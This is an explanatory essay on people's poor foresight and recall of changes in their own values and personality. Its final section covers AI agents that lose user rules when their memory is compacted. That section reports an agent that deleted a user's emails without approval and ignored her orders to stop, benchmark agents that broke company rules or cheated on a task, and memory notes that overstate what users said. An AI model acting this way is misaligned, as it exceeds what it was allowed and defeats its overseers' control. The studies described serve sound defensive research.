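Even clear results on life satisfaction would be weak evidence about whether Marta can foresee a change in her values. Harris and Busseri suggest that people may think life satisfaction is easier to change than character, and may notice changes in it more.

Recent evidence supports the first suggestion. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated life satisfaction as changing more than the typical characteristic, and all five broad personality traits as changing less. Wright and colleagues then examined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and found that the average changes in the traits were comparable to the change in life satisfaction, and sometimes larger.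 In Ross's terms, people apply a theory of change to their happiness and a theory of stability to their personality, so they could overestimate how much their happiness will change and underestimate how much their personality will.

The participants were judging the population, and a person can see herself differently from people in general. The list also did not include values. The closest measure in the eight surveys was the importance of religion, and its average level changed less over the lifespan than any of the other 31 measures. That average doesn't show how much individuals changed, because equal numbers may find and lose religion.

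Predicting a change in satisfaction also differs from predicting a change in values in a way that correlations would not show. People who expect to be less satisfied at 70 are expecting bad health or loneliness, which they can foresee by looking at older people. To predict that their values will change, they have to suppose that they will come to disagree with their present views, and the new values will usually look like a mistake by their present standards. People may therefore find it harder, or less pleasant, to predict a change in values.

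### Predictions about values and personality

Molouki and colleagues appear to have run the only published study that recorded people's predictions about their own values and later checked them. The study was small and short. Nobody seems to have run one over ten years, the period that people considered in the 2013 surveys.

Researchers followed 155 American college students from December 2013 to December 2014, and 203 graduating students from May to September 2016. The average age in both groups was about 22. At the start, the students rated their personalities and the importance of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and predicted the ratings they would give at the end. When that date came, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. The second group also took a ten-question factual quiz at each date and predicted their scores.

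Molouki and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of measurements and expressed them as Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation. With the signs dropped:

| Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Predicted change against actual change | −0.72 |
| Remembered change against actual change | −0.51 |
| Predicted change against remembered change | −0.18 |

The last row shows the gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found by comparing different age groups, and it is by far the smallest. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the 2013 surveys understated the illusion, because they compared predicted change with remembered change, which was too small. Ratings of values followed the general pattern in both groups.

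However, noise inflates actual change more than the other two, and one result suggests that it did so here. The ten-question personality scale was the only measure that departed from the pattern, while the less reliable five-question scale showed it clearly. If the illusion were as large as the first row implies, a better questionnaire should not make it harder to find. This is only a hint, because it rests on a single exception. The values scale had one question for each value, so it was probably closer in noise to the five-question scale.

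The result is firmer when researchers keep the signs of the prediction errors, because random errors then cancel out. The students expected to improve more than they did (d = 0.22). Molouki and colleagues traced this to people who got worse without having expected to. On the five-question scale in the first group, 78 students fell by an average of 12.3 points out of 100 after predicting a rise of 3.6. The other 77 rose by an average of 13.1 points after predicting a rise of 7.7. The average error was therefore much larger among those who declined (15.9 points) than among the others (5.3 points).

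Much of that contrast would appear even if the students had no foresight. If all 155 had predicted the same rise of 5.7 points, and their ratings had then gone up or down at random, the errors would have been about 18 points for those whose ratings fell and 7 for those whose ratings rose. The students did slightly better than this, but that may not be foresight either. A student who accidentally rated herself too low in 2013 would tend to predict a higher rating and also to give one a year later. The remaining finding is that young people expect to get better and on average don't, or not by as much as they expect.

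"Better" is an odd way to describe a change in values. Molouki and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people how they would feel if each of ten values became more or less important to them. People liked the thought of an increase for nine of the ten, so the researchers counted higher ratings as improvement. But someone who predicts that security, pleasure, achievement and kindness will all matter more to her in a year hasn't predicted which she would give up for another, and most worries about a change in values are about such trade-offs.

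#### A larger set of forecasts

Existing data may allow a better test. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to test whether AI assistants notice when a user's preferences have changed. To make these users realistic, Li and colleagues first surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale and forecast their ratings for every remaining survey. More than half of the preferences came from categories that Li and colleagues call value-based, including helping others at personal cost, following social norms and attitudes to risk.

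Li and colleagues point out that these forecasts allow a direct test of projection bias, which implies that people will forecast less change than they later report. They themselves used the ratings to decide how often an event in a simulated user's life should change that user's preferences. Participants had named an experience they were planning, such as a trip, and six preferences it might affect. In 17.5% of the cases where the experience had happened or was under way, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points in two weeks.

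Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of that estimate. These cases would have made a useful control group, because the same kind of person rated the same kind of preference twice without the event happening in between. If ratings changed nearly as often in that group, the event had little to do with the change.

Seven surveys also make it possible to separate random error from real change, which two interviews with Pennsylvania voters did not allow. Random error should make two ratings differ by about the same amount whether two weeks or twelve have passed, but real change should make the difference grow over time. A researcher could then compare how fast the differences grow with how fast people predicted they would grow, which would remove the constant part due to error.

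Ellenberg's objection would still apply, because participants forecast a rating and not the chance of a change, as the Pennsylvania voters had done. Thirteen weeks is also a short time for a value to change. Of the 160 participants, 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, so the results would apply most directly to people who do that work.

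## How much a feeling of not having changed is worth as evidence

People forecast their own changes poorly, but they might still notice them afterwards. They usually check by comparing their present view with the one they remember having. The feeling of not having changed is useful evidence if people who have stayed the same have it more often than people who have changed, just as a medical test is useful if sick and healthy people tend to get different results.

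### A test that nearly everyone passes

In the party-identification panel that Niemi and colleagues analysed, about 22% of people changed their identification between 1972 and 1976, leaving out those who ended up merely leaning toward a party. In the whole panel, 91.1% of those who had changed reported no change, as did 96.1% of those who had not changed.

Imagine 1,000 people with these rates.

1. 220 have changed and 780 have not.
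2. Of the 220, 91.1% report no change. That is about 200 misses, which leaves 20 hits.
3. Of the 780, 96.1% correctly report no change. That is about 750 people, which leaves 30 false alarms.
4. So 950 people report no change, and 200 of them (21%) have changed.
5. Another 50 people report a change, and 20 of them (39% before rounding) have changed.

Before the interviewer asks, a person from this group has a 22% chance of having changed. If she says that she hasn't, the chance falls to 21%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, does the same calculation in one line:

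P(changed, given "no change") = (0.22 × 0.911) / (0.22 × 0.911 + 0.78 × 0.961) = 0.21

Of the people who had changed, 91.1% reported no change, as did 96.1% of those who hadn't. The ratio of these rates is 0.95, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the report carried no information, so a feeling of not having changed is very weak evidence. A report of change is better evidence. It came from 8.9% of the people who had changed and 3.9% of those who hadn't, a ratio of 2.3. Even so, most of the people who reported a change hadn't changed.

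Those reports of change weren't very stable either. Of the people who told interviewers in 1972 that they had changed party identification at some point, 91% contradicted themselves in 1974 or 1976, though sometimes only about the year of the change.

#### What the calculation assumes

The 21% applies to people like those in that panel, over four years, on a question with three possible positions. The figures differ by age. Among the high school seniors whom researchers followed from 1965 to 1973, 42% changed, including 37% of those who said they had not changed and 59% of those who said they had. The seniors' feelings were more informative than their elders', mainly because more seniors were willing to say that they had changed.

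The starting chance also depends on what else a person knows. If Marta has moved to another city, married and found new friends since she was 30, she might put the chance that her politics have changed at 50%. With the ratio of 0.95, feeling that they haven't would lower it to 49%.

People who leaned toward a party in 1976 could not always report a change, so these figures exclude them. Among the others, 22.4% had changed and 3.6% remembered a change. If all of that 3.6% were right, 18.8% had changed but reported no change, which is 19.5% of those who reported none. Feeling unchanged therefore lowers the chance that someone had changed by at most about three points, from 22.4% to 19.5%.

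The assumption about measurement error is the most likely to fail, because some of the recorded changes were probably noise. The next table repeats the calculation, assuming that people who had not really changed reported a change 3.9% of the time, whatever the interviewers had recorded.

| Share of recorded changes that were noise | Chance of real change | After "I haven't changed" | After "I have changed" |
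|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 21% | 39% |
| Half | 11% | 10% | 31% |
| Three-quarters | 5.5% | 4.4% | 26% |
| Nine-tenths | 2.2% | 1.1% | 24% |

With more noise, the feeling becomes a better test in relative terms, and in the last row it halves the chance that a person has changed. But even without the feeling, that chance is only about 2%, so people can be confident that they haven't changed mostly because change is rare.

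The result holds for the Pennsylvania voters' ratings of issues and candidates as well as for party labels. These voters reported a change about as often for ratings that had stayed the same as for ratings that had moved.

### The case for the later judgement

All of this assumes that the earlier answer was correct and the recalled one is wrong, but researchers in education and medicine have long argued that the earlier answer may be the mistaken one.

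In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) trace the argument to a puzzle that George Howard and colleagues described in 1979. After a programme meant to make people less dogmatic, the group rated itself as more dogmatic than before, yet in interviews the participants said the programme had done them good. Howard and colleagues suggested that it had changed the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard afterwards. They called this a response shift.

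Their remedy was the then-test. After the programme, participants rate themselves as they are now, then use their present understanding to rate how they were at the beginning. Suppose a man rated his dogmatism at 3 out of 10 before the programme and 5 after it, but now thinks he was a 7 at the beginning. His original ratings show a rise of 2 points, but comparing the 5 with his then-test rating shows a fall of 2. Howard and colleagues would trust the fall, because he made both of those ratings with the same understanding of dogmatism.

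A then-test differs from asking someone to remember an old answer. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of brain tumour patients, a research nurse told patients to judge afresh how they had been, and not to try to remember and copy their first ratings.

Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz extended the idea in 1999. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation and gave it three components. Vanier and colleagues illustrate each one:

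- **Recalibration** is a change in a person's internal standard. Someone rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then he has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3.
- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much the parts of something matter. After a car crash that leaves her with a lasting disability, a woman may give friendships more weight than physical fitness when she rates her quality of life.
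- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what the thing is. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion, which he used to think of as physical, as part of mental health.

Recalibration is easy to believe when a person could not have imagined the experience beforehand. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* explains that its research team chose a retrospective questionnaire because patients had made remarks such as "I never knew that I could feel like this." Before treatment, these patients could hardly have rated themselves accurately on a scale whose top they had never experienced.

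Marta could defend her recollection in the same way. At 30 she circled 3, and at 40 she says 5. Perhaps she has since met people who vandalize the cameras that enforce the charge, and by comparison her old grumbling no longer seems to her like opposition. Her 5 is wrong if the interviewer asked what she had circled, but it may be a better answer than 3 if he asked how strongly she had opposed the charge by the standard she uses today.

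The dispute is about R − A1, the gap between the recalled answer (R) and the recorded one (A1). Memory psychologists call it an error of recollection. If R comes from a then-test, Howard's followers call it a response shift. The gap alone can't show which description is right.

#### What response shift means for values

Response shift affects some questions more than others, and it probably explains little of the party-identification result, at least for people who switched parties. "Republican" may have had somewhat different associations in 1976 than in 1972, but hardly different enough for someone to name a different party without changing allegiance.

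Ratings of values are more likely to miss a change in what a person means by the words. Suppose a man rates the importance of fairness at 6 out of 7 when he is 20, and by fairness he means equal shares. At 45 he gives the same rating, but now means that people should get what they have earned. The ratings recorded at the time are misleading here because they show no change. He might notice the change if he remembers what he used to argue for, but that memory is subject to the usual errors.

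Vanier and colleagues describe reprioritization, which is part of response shift, as a change in the respondent's values. Someone measuring quality of life has to remove it, but someone studying whether a person's values have changed is trying to detect it.

### Separating a new standard from a bad memory

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with an invented patient, Bill, who had a prostate operation six months ago. He rates his health at 5 out of 10. He thinks he must have been a 9 before the operation, because he wasn't as bad then as he is now, though he believes he said 6 at the time. His file shows that he said 3. Bill had not known how bad the symptoms could get, so his standard may have changed. He had also forgotten how anxious he used to be, so his memory has failed as well.

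There are three ways to calculate how his health changed:

- His two recorded answers, 3 and 5, give an improvement of 2 points.
- His present answer and his then-test rating, 5 and 9, give a decline of 4.
- McPhail and Haines correct the decline for his memory. He remembers saying 6 when he had said 3, an error of 3 points, so the decline shrinks to 1.

They tried this on 101 patients in a Brisbane hospital, who were 73 years old on average and typically stayed 38 days. Patients rated their health from 0 to 100 within three days of admission and again just before they went home. At the second assessment they also took a then-test and a recall test, which asked them to remember their first rating.

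| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| On admission | 63.2 |
| At discharge | 72.5 |
| Then-test: how they now judged their health on admission | 45.7 |
| Recall test: what they thought they had answered on admission | 47.5 |

Patients' recorded answers showed an improvement of 9 points. The then-test, in which patients look back and rate their earlier health, showed an improvement of 27 points, or 11 after correction for faulty recall. On a related health index, 83% of patients had a clinically meaningful gap between recorded and perceived change before the correction, and 8% had one after it. McPhail and Haines concluded that faulty recall explained much of the disagreement.

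Their arithmetic allows another reading. Write Th for the then-test rating and Rc for the recalled answer. The corrected change is (A2 − Th) + (Rc − A1), which rearranges to

(A2 − A1) + (Rc − Th)

The corrected figure therefore matches the recorded one whenever patients give the same answer to the then-test and the recall test. The average answers were nearly the same, at 45.7 and 47.5. If patients could remember their old answers and their standards had not changed, both averages should have been near 63. So patients had misremembered their old answers, or their standards had changed, or both.

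A patient who can't remember a number from 38 days ago will probably estimate how ill she was and rate that by today's standard, which makes her answer to the recall test a second then-test. The patients had also just filled in the same form twice, which would make it tempting to repeat an answer. So the study can't rule out response shift, though it does show that the patients could not recover their old answers.

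Other attempts run into the same problem. *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* also found that recall error and supposed response shift largely went together, with an agreement of 0.68 where 1 would be perfect. Patients with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress remembered their earlier health as worse than they had reported at the time. A study of knee surgery, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, concedes that nobody has a valid method for separating the two. It counted a discrepancy as meaningful only if it reached 10 points on a 100-point scale. This threshold removes small random errors but not larger errors in memory, such as one of 20 points.

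Interviews with patients can show how they arrive at their ratings, but interviewers may find what they are looking for. *Response shifting* reviews 14 qualitative studies, all of which inferred that response shift had occurred. Patients described comparing themselves with sicker people or lowering their idea of a good life, so some of their standards probably did change. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a qualitative study of how people answer then-tests, concludes that these tests swap one set of biases for another.

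Vanier and colleagues list Ross's implicit theories among the rival explanations that researchers have to rule out when they use a then-test. The study skills course was useless, but comparing students' present skills with their remembered ones would have shown an improvement. A then-test advocate could have defended that result by saying that students marked down their original skills because the course had taught them how bad those skills had been.

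A person's later judgement of their past deserves more trust when they can point to something they have since learned about the scale, such as how much a kidney stone hurts. Forgetting also changes how the past looks, and it may feel the same as learning.

### Where people do notice change: personality

People's sense of whether they have changed is better evidence about personality than about attitudes, partly because they are readier to say that their personality has changed. *Self-Perceptions of Stability and Change in Personality at Midlife* followed up 2,242 middle-aged Americans after six to nine years and found that 52.5% thought they had stayed the same, 38.5% that they had changed a little and 9% that they had changed a good deal. These answers varied enough to be informative, whereas an answer that nine people in ten give can carry very little information. However, the study concluded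 that people's perceptions were largely inaccurate.

Results for students were more encouraging. In *Do people know how their personality has changed?*, Robins (2005) reports on 290 students who filled in a questionnaire on the five broad traits when they entered college and again four years later, when they also rated how much they had changed on each trait. Most thought they had changed substantially. According to Chung, Robins and colleagues (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Self-Esteem During Emerging Adulthood*, the correlations between perceived and measured change ranged from 0.15 to 0.33.

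These figures mean that, if perceived and measured changes both follow a normal distribution, a student who believes she has gained more than most on some trait will be right, according to her scores, 55% to 61% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Her real accuracy may be higher, because part of each measured change is noise that nobody could perceive. If noise made up half of the variance in the measured changes, a correlation of 0.33 would be 0.47 without it, and she would be right about 66% of the time. Her real accuracy could also be lower, because students gave their final ratings and their views on how they had changed at about the same time, and a confident mood could have raised both.

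A 16-week study, *Do people know how they've changed?* (2019), found an average correlation of 0.49 between perceived and measured change. But in 39% of the responses, people perceived a change in the opposite direction from the measured one.

Changes in self-esteem appear to be even easier to judge. Chung and colleagues used the same college study, in which 295 students completed a self-esteem scale six times over four years. At the end, 67% thought their self-esteem had risen, 21% thought it had stayed the same and 12% thought it had fallen. Students who thought it had risen generally had rising scores (standardized coefficient 0.56).

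But students who arrived with high self-esteem were more likely to believe it had grown, though it tended to grow less in them than in others. Perhaps they felt good at the end, assumed that college improves people, and inferred a rise. When students' grades improved, their self-esteem scores tended to rise too, but they were no more likely to perceive a rise, so students also missed some changes that had an identifiable cause.

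#### What other people add

A student who rates both her personality and how much it has changed could make the same mistake in both ratings. Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2019), in *Personality change*, followed 1,630 older adults, with an average age of 62.5, over three rounds about six and a half years apart. In each round, participants rated their own personalities, and someone who knew them rated them too. In the last round, both also reported how much they thought the participant had changed.

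| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Change in own ratings and change in the other person's ratings | Strong |
| Remembered change and change in ratings, same reporter | Moderate |
| Own remembered change and the other person's remembered change | Modest |
| One reporter's remembered change and the other's change in ratings | Little |

The strong agreement in the top row is good evidence that many of these people really did change, since noise in one person's answers would not match noise in another's. The two people's repeated ratings mostly tracked the same changes, so if participants had noticed those changes in themselves, their recollections should have matched the other person's ratings better than they did in the bottom row. Much of the moderate agreement in the second row may therefore come from habits of answering, or a mood, that affected both the participants' own ratings and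 their recollections.

The result probably doesn't always hold. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* describes the findings of such studies as inconsistent, and several of the other studies covered younger people over two years or less.

If Marta asks a friend whether she has changed, she gets only a second fallible memory. She would learn more by comparing a description of her that a friend wrote ten years ago with one the same friend writes today.

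### Changed, in which direction, and for the better

Someone who looks back and decides that she is "much the same, only a bit wiser" is judging whether she has changed, in which direction, and whether the change was an improvement. The evidence differs for each of these judgments.

The party-identification panel is relevant to whether people have changed. A person's feeling of not having changed is almost no evidence that they haven't, while a feeling of having changed is slight evidence that they have.

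Most of the personality studies measured whether people could tell the direction in which they had changed, and people did only slightly better than chance. People can get the direction wrong even when their political attitudes have completely reversed. Of the 71 high school seniors who had switched from one party to the other by 1973, only 38% reported the switch correctly. To judge the direction of her change, Marta needs her old answer and a scale whose meaning hasn't changed. Otherwise, the man who became less dogmatic would conclude that he had become more so.

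Evidence about whether a change was for the better is scarcer. *Well-being Changes from Year to Year* (2021), which uses a long-running German survey, reports that people on average remember their lives as having improved over the past year, while the ratings they give their lives each year fall slightly. The memories may be flattering, or the ratings may be falling because people come to expect more of life. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

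A person also has to judge a change in her values by the values she has now. Suppose a woman put loyalty above honesty at 25 and honesty above loyalty at 50. At 50 she will think she has improved, but she would also think so if she had changed in the opposite direction. She would be about as likely to approve of a good change as of a bad one, so the ratio in the earlier calculation is close to 1 and her approval is almost no evidence that the change was good. The tendency to disparage distant past selves makes approval even more likely.

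Studies of skills can avoid this circle by using an outside measure, such as the grades that did not rise after the study skills course. No study of values had such a measure. The nearest substitute may be a person's disapproval of how they have changed. A man who thinks he has become colder and dislikes it still values warmth, so his values may have changed less than his conduct. People also tend to flatter themselves, so his unflattering judgment is better evidence than the woman's satisfaction.

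## What AI agents lose when their memory is summarized

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, connected to tools that let it do things such as send email or run commands on a computer. A person judging her own past has to rely on what she remembers, but the software that runs an agent often saves a complete record of what people told the agent and what it did. Even so, the agent usually acts on a summary of that record.

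### How an agent remembers

Suppose a manager tells an agent that handles a company's correspondence never to email anyone outside the company. The model's general knowledge and habits are in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and these normally stay fixed while the model works. The manager's rule therefore exists only in the text that the software sends to the model, which processes that text again at every step.

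The text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and a single long task can produce several hundred thousand tokens.

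An agent can also save notes outside its context window, and the software later puts them back in. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a version that keeps these notes separate from the conversation. Some agents rewrite the notes that describe their own character.

When the window is nearly full, most agent software uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary, usually written by the same model. Testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, does this by default when the window is 90% full. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, compaction is also useful because a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows.

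OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. According to its documentation, *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk and only the text that the model receives changes. But the agent's next action depends on that text.

An agent could in principle go back to the saved history. Salle and colleagues tested this by writing the whole history to a file before each compaction and putting the file's location in the summary. On three sets of long tasks, agents with the file scored no better than agents with only the summary. A saved history might still help when agents can't reread their work in other files, as they could in these tests.

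### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting emails in bulk. Over three minutes she asked it what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

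Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

The explanation is also uncertain. It comes from Yue, and the accounts don't include the summary, so readers can't check whether it contained her instruction. She had earlier removed the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because she sent them after the deletions had begun.

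Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, simulated the case 100 times with an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and was instructed to suggest deletions but wait for the user's approval before acting. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion.

No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out (37%).

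When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summaries may have changed the task as well as dropped the instruction. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

A comparison of the same sessions before and after compaction can't rule out that the message to continue caused some of the deletions. To separate the effect of the message from that of compaction, a researcher has to send the same message to agents that still have their full history.

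### One rule, with and without compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) made that comparison with seven models from different companies. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine work, the agent received a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule, for example to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's action, such as the address on the email, so the result didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the agent wrote.

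Chen ran 1,323 of these episodes, 189 in each of seven conditions. Four of the conditions show what compaction does:

| What the agent had to go on | Episodes in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The rule, in the full history | 0% |
| The rule, then one compaction | 30% |
| The rule, then one compaction, with the rule copied back unsummarized | 0% |

A separate language model judged whether each compacted history still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it didn't. Some of these histories came from conditions in which Chen had tampered with the text, but the rates were similar, 0% and 40%, in 81 episodes that three models judged by majority vote.

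An agent that has lost the rule thus behaves much like one that never had it. The best evidence that the missing rule is the cause comes from a smaller test on one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule 60% of the time when its summary left the rule out, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule with a long history that Chen had not compacted, so length alone was not the problem.

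#### Rules that training had already taught

Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write only in English. The other four were norms that models tend to follow without being told to, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by 6 points for the general norms.

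This is what we would expect if the general norms are in the weights, which compaction doesn't change, and the company policies are only in the context. A developer who tests whether an agent still refuses to leak personal data after a long session will probably find that it does, and may wrongly conclude that the agent's other rules have survived too.

#### Who writes the summary

Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries, using only the five company policies. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes per cell.

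| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke no rules after compaction in the main test, but it broke them 53% of the time when it acted on summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, so its good record came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summary, not on which model acts on it. That is mostly right, but the acting model matters too. In the first row, where both models acted on DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude did. The summary seems to determine whether the rule is still there, and if it is gone, how often the acting model does the forbidden thing depends on that model's habits.

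#### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the length allowed from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. A method that always kept the oldest message never lost the rule, because the rule was in that message. Rules also survived in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many programs leave out of compaction.

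Chen wrote each request to conflict with a rule and set tight limits on the length of the summaries, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often working agents break rules. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM to 59% for DeepSeek and Kimi. With only 27 episodes for each model in each condition, some of these differences are probably due to chance. For example, DeepSeek broke rules more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never had a rule (37%). Chen takes this as a sign that a compacted rule can be worse than none, but the gap is only six episodes.

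The remedy, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is to keep the rules separate from the history and copy them back word for word after every compaction. It took about 47 tokens. With pinning, agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Pinning works only for rules that someone can quote, so it wouldn't protect a preference that a user showed through months of small corrections but never stated.

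### How much ordinary summaries lose

Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent. They used a language model to list the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another to check whether the next summary kept them. About 81% survived. The losses depended heavily on the type of constraint:

| Type of constraint | Lost in the next summary |
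|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Only 3 of the 269 constraints were contradicted by the summary, so nearly all of the loss was omission.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long histories, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. The gap between this and Salle and colleagues' 81% is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues didn't count the main task as a constraint. Excluding instructions about what to build, Salle and colleagues' users lost about a quarter of their instructions. Wang and colleagues also used mostly small models, put the instruction at the start of the history, and in two of their three settings joined separate conversations to make the history long enough. Their 17% shows how badly summaries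 can do, but the 81% is closer to what a programmer would experience.

Both teams suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue. An agent can't continue without knowing what it is building, but it can continue without knowing which files it must not touch. If so, asking for the rules should help, but it helps only partly. Salle and colleagues' instructions for writing summaries explicitly requested constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped many. Wang and colleagues did better by having a small model copy each constraint from the user's messages into a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them.

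#### Summaries of summaries

In a long task, each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that is left out once is unlikely to return. Salle and colleagues tracked the loss of rules in a test where agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65.

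The first compaction removed 31% of the rules, and each later round removed only about 7% of those still left. The tenth summary still contained 36% of the rules, but it would have contained fewer than 3% if every round had removed 31%. Losses also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 typically left out 0.51 of the three rules in a summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. GPT-5.4, a newer model from the same company as GPT-5.3-Codex, left out 1.76, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

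These losses did not explain the cheating in this test, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Cheating could also cause such losses, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

A fact can also disappear because software cuts a summary to length, even if no model judged the fact unimportant. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one line about a user's favourite skincare brand through 50 sessions. After session 8, the line was 40% of the way through a short summary. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was 93% of the way through. The next rewrites exceeded their word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the brand. By session 50, the only remaining mention of skincare was about the user's niece.

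### Notes that go beyond the history

Stored notes can also contain things that never happened. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that memory software had written from conversations and found that 17% to 21% lacked adequate support in the earlier conversation. Typically, each fact in such a note had been mentioned, but the note combined them into a stronger claim. If a user mentioned a new job and a move to Boston, the note might record that she moved because of the job. The percentages are approximate because language models judged whether each note was supported, and their search of the history was limited.

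Other models that screened the notes accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones. Once a note is stored, an agent may treat it as fact and never return to the conversation it came from.

Several surveys warn that a recorded preference can grow stronger each time a model rewrites it. Someone who mentions that she rather likes window seats might end up with a note saying she refuses any other seat. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) diagrams this progression as an illustrative case but doesn't measure how often it happens. Liu and Zhao's figures make it plausible because they show that notes can overstate their sources, but they don't track the strength of a preference from one rewrite to the next.

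#### Preferences that spread to the wrong task

Even an accurate note can change an agent's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with notes about the user's private life. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue and has a note that the user likes to skim novels. The researchers tested whether it would choose a quick check of the data over a thorough one.

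These 105 tasks covered fields such as health care, finance and law. The researchers ran each task with no notes, with neutral notes, and with notes that showed an irrelevant trait such as impatience or thrift. They measured what share of the important settings were worse than in the run without notes. With neutral notes, 5% to 12% of the settings got worse, depending on the model. With notes about irrelevant traits, 38% to 83% got worse, and all eight models were affected.

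Dabas and colleagues call this a worst-case test. They rewrote each task up to four times to make the effect as large as possible, so the results show that models are susceptible but don't measure how often the problem occurs. Some of the effect came from shared words, as when a note about economy flights preceded a setting called "economy". When the researchers replaced the notes with ones about the same trait from other tasks, the effect was 85% as large in one model and 41% as large in another.

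The effect also persisted when three widely used memory programs selected what to store. These programs often dropped the circumstances in which the user had expressed a preference. "She skims novels on holiday" could become "she prefers speed", which reads as if it applied to everything. A warning to ignore irrelevant notes helped only partly. In one model, it reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral notes.

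### Compared with human memory

Marta fills a gap in her memory with her present opinion. An agent whose summary omits a rule instead proceeds as if nobody had stated one, without inventing a false version. In Chen's episodes, the agent then relied on what it had learned in training, much as people rely on general beliefs about how stable their opinions are.

A researcher who knows what someone thinks now can usually predict which way they will misremember an old attitude, but what an agent forgets depends on what the summary was for. An agent that forgets a ban on deleting files hasn't come to favour deletion. It would be just as likely to forget an instruction to delete them if that instruction didn't seem necessary for the next step.

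Stored notes are closer to human memory. If a note turns separate facts about a job and a move into a claim that one caused the other, the error resembles that of the students who merged a real memory of watching television with the moment they first heard about the Challenger explosion. But the memory program has no present opinion to protect, so the motives Greenwald proposed for people have no obvious counterpart in it.

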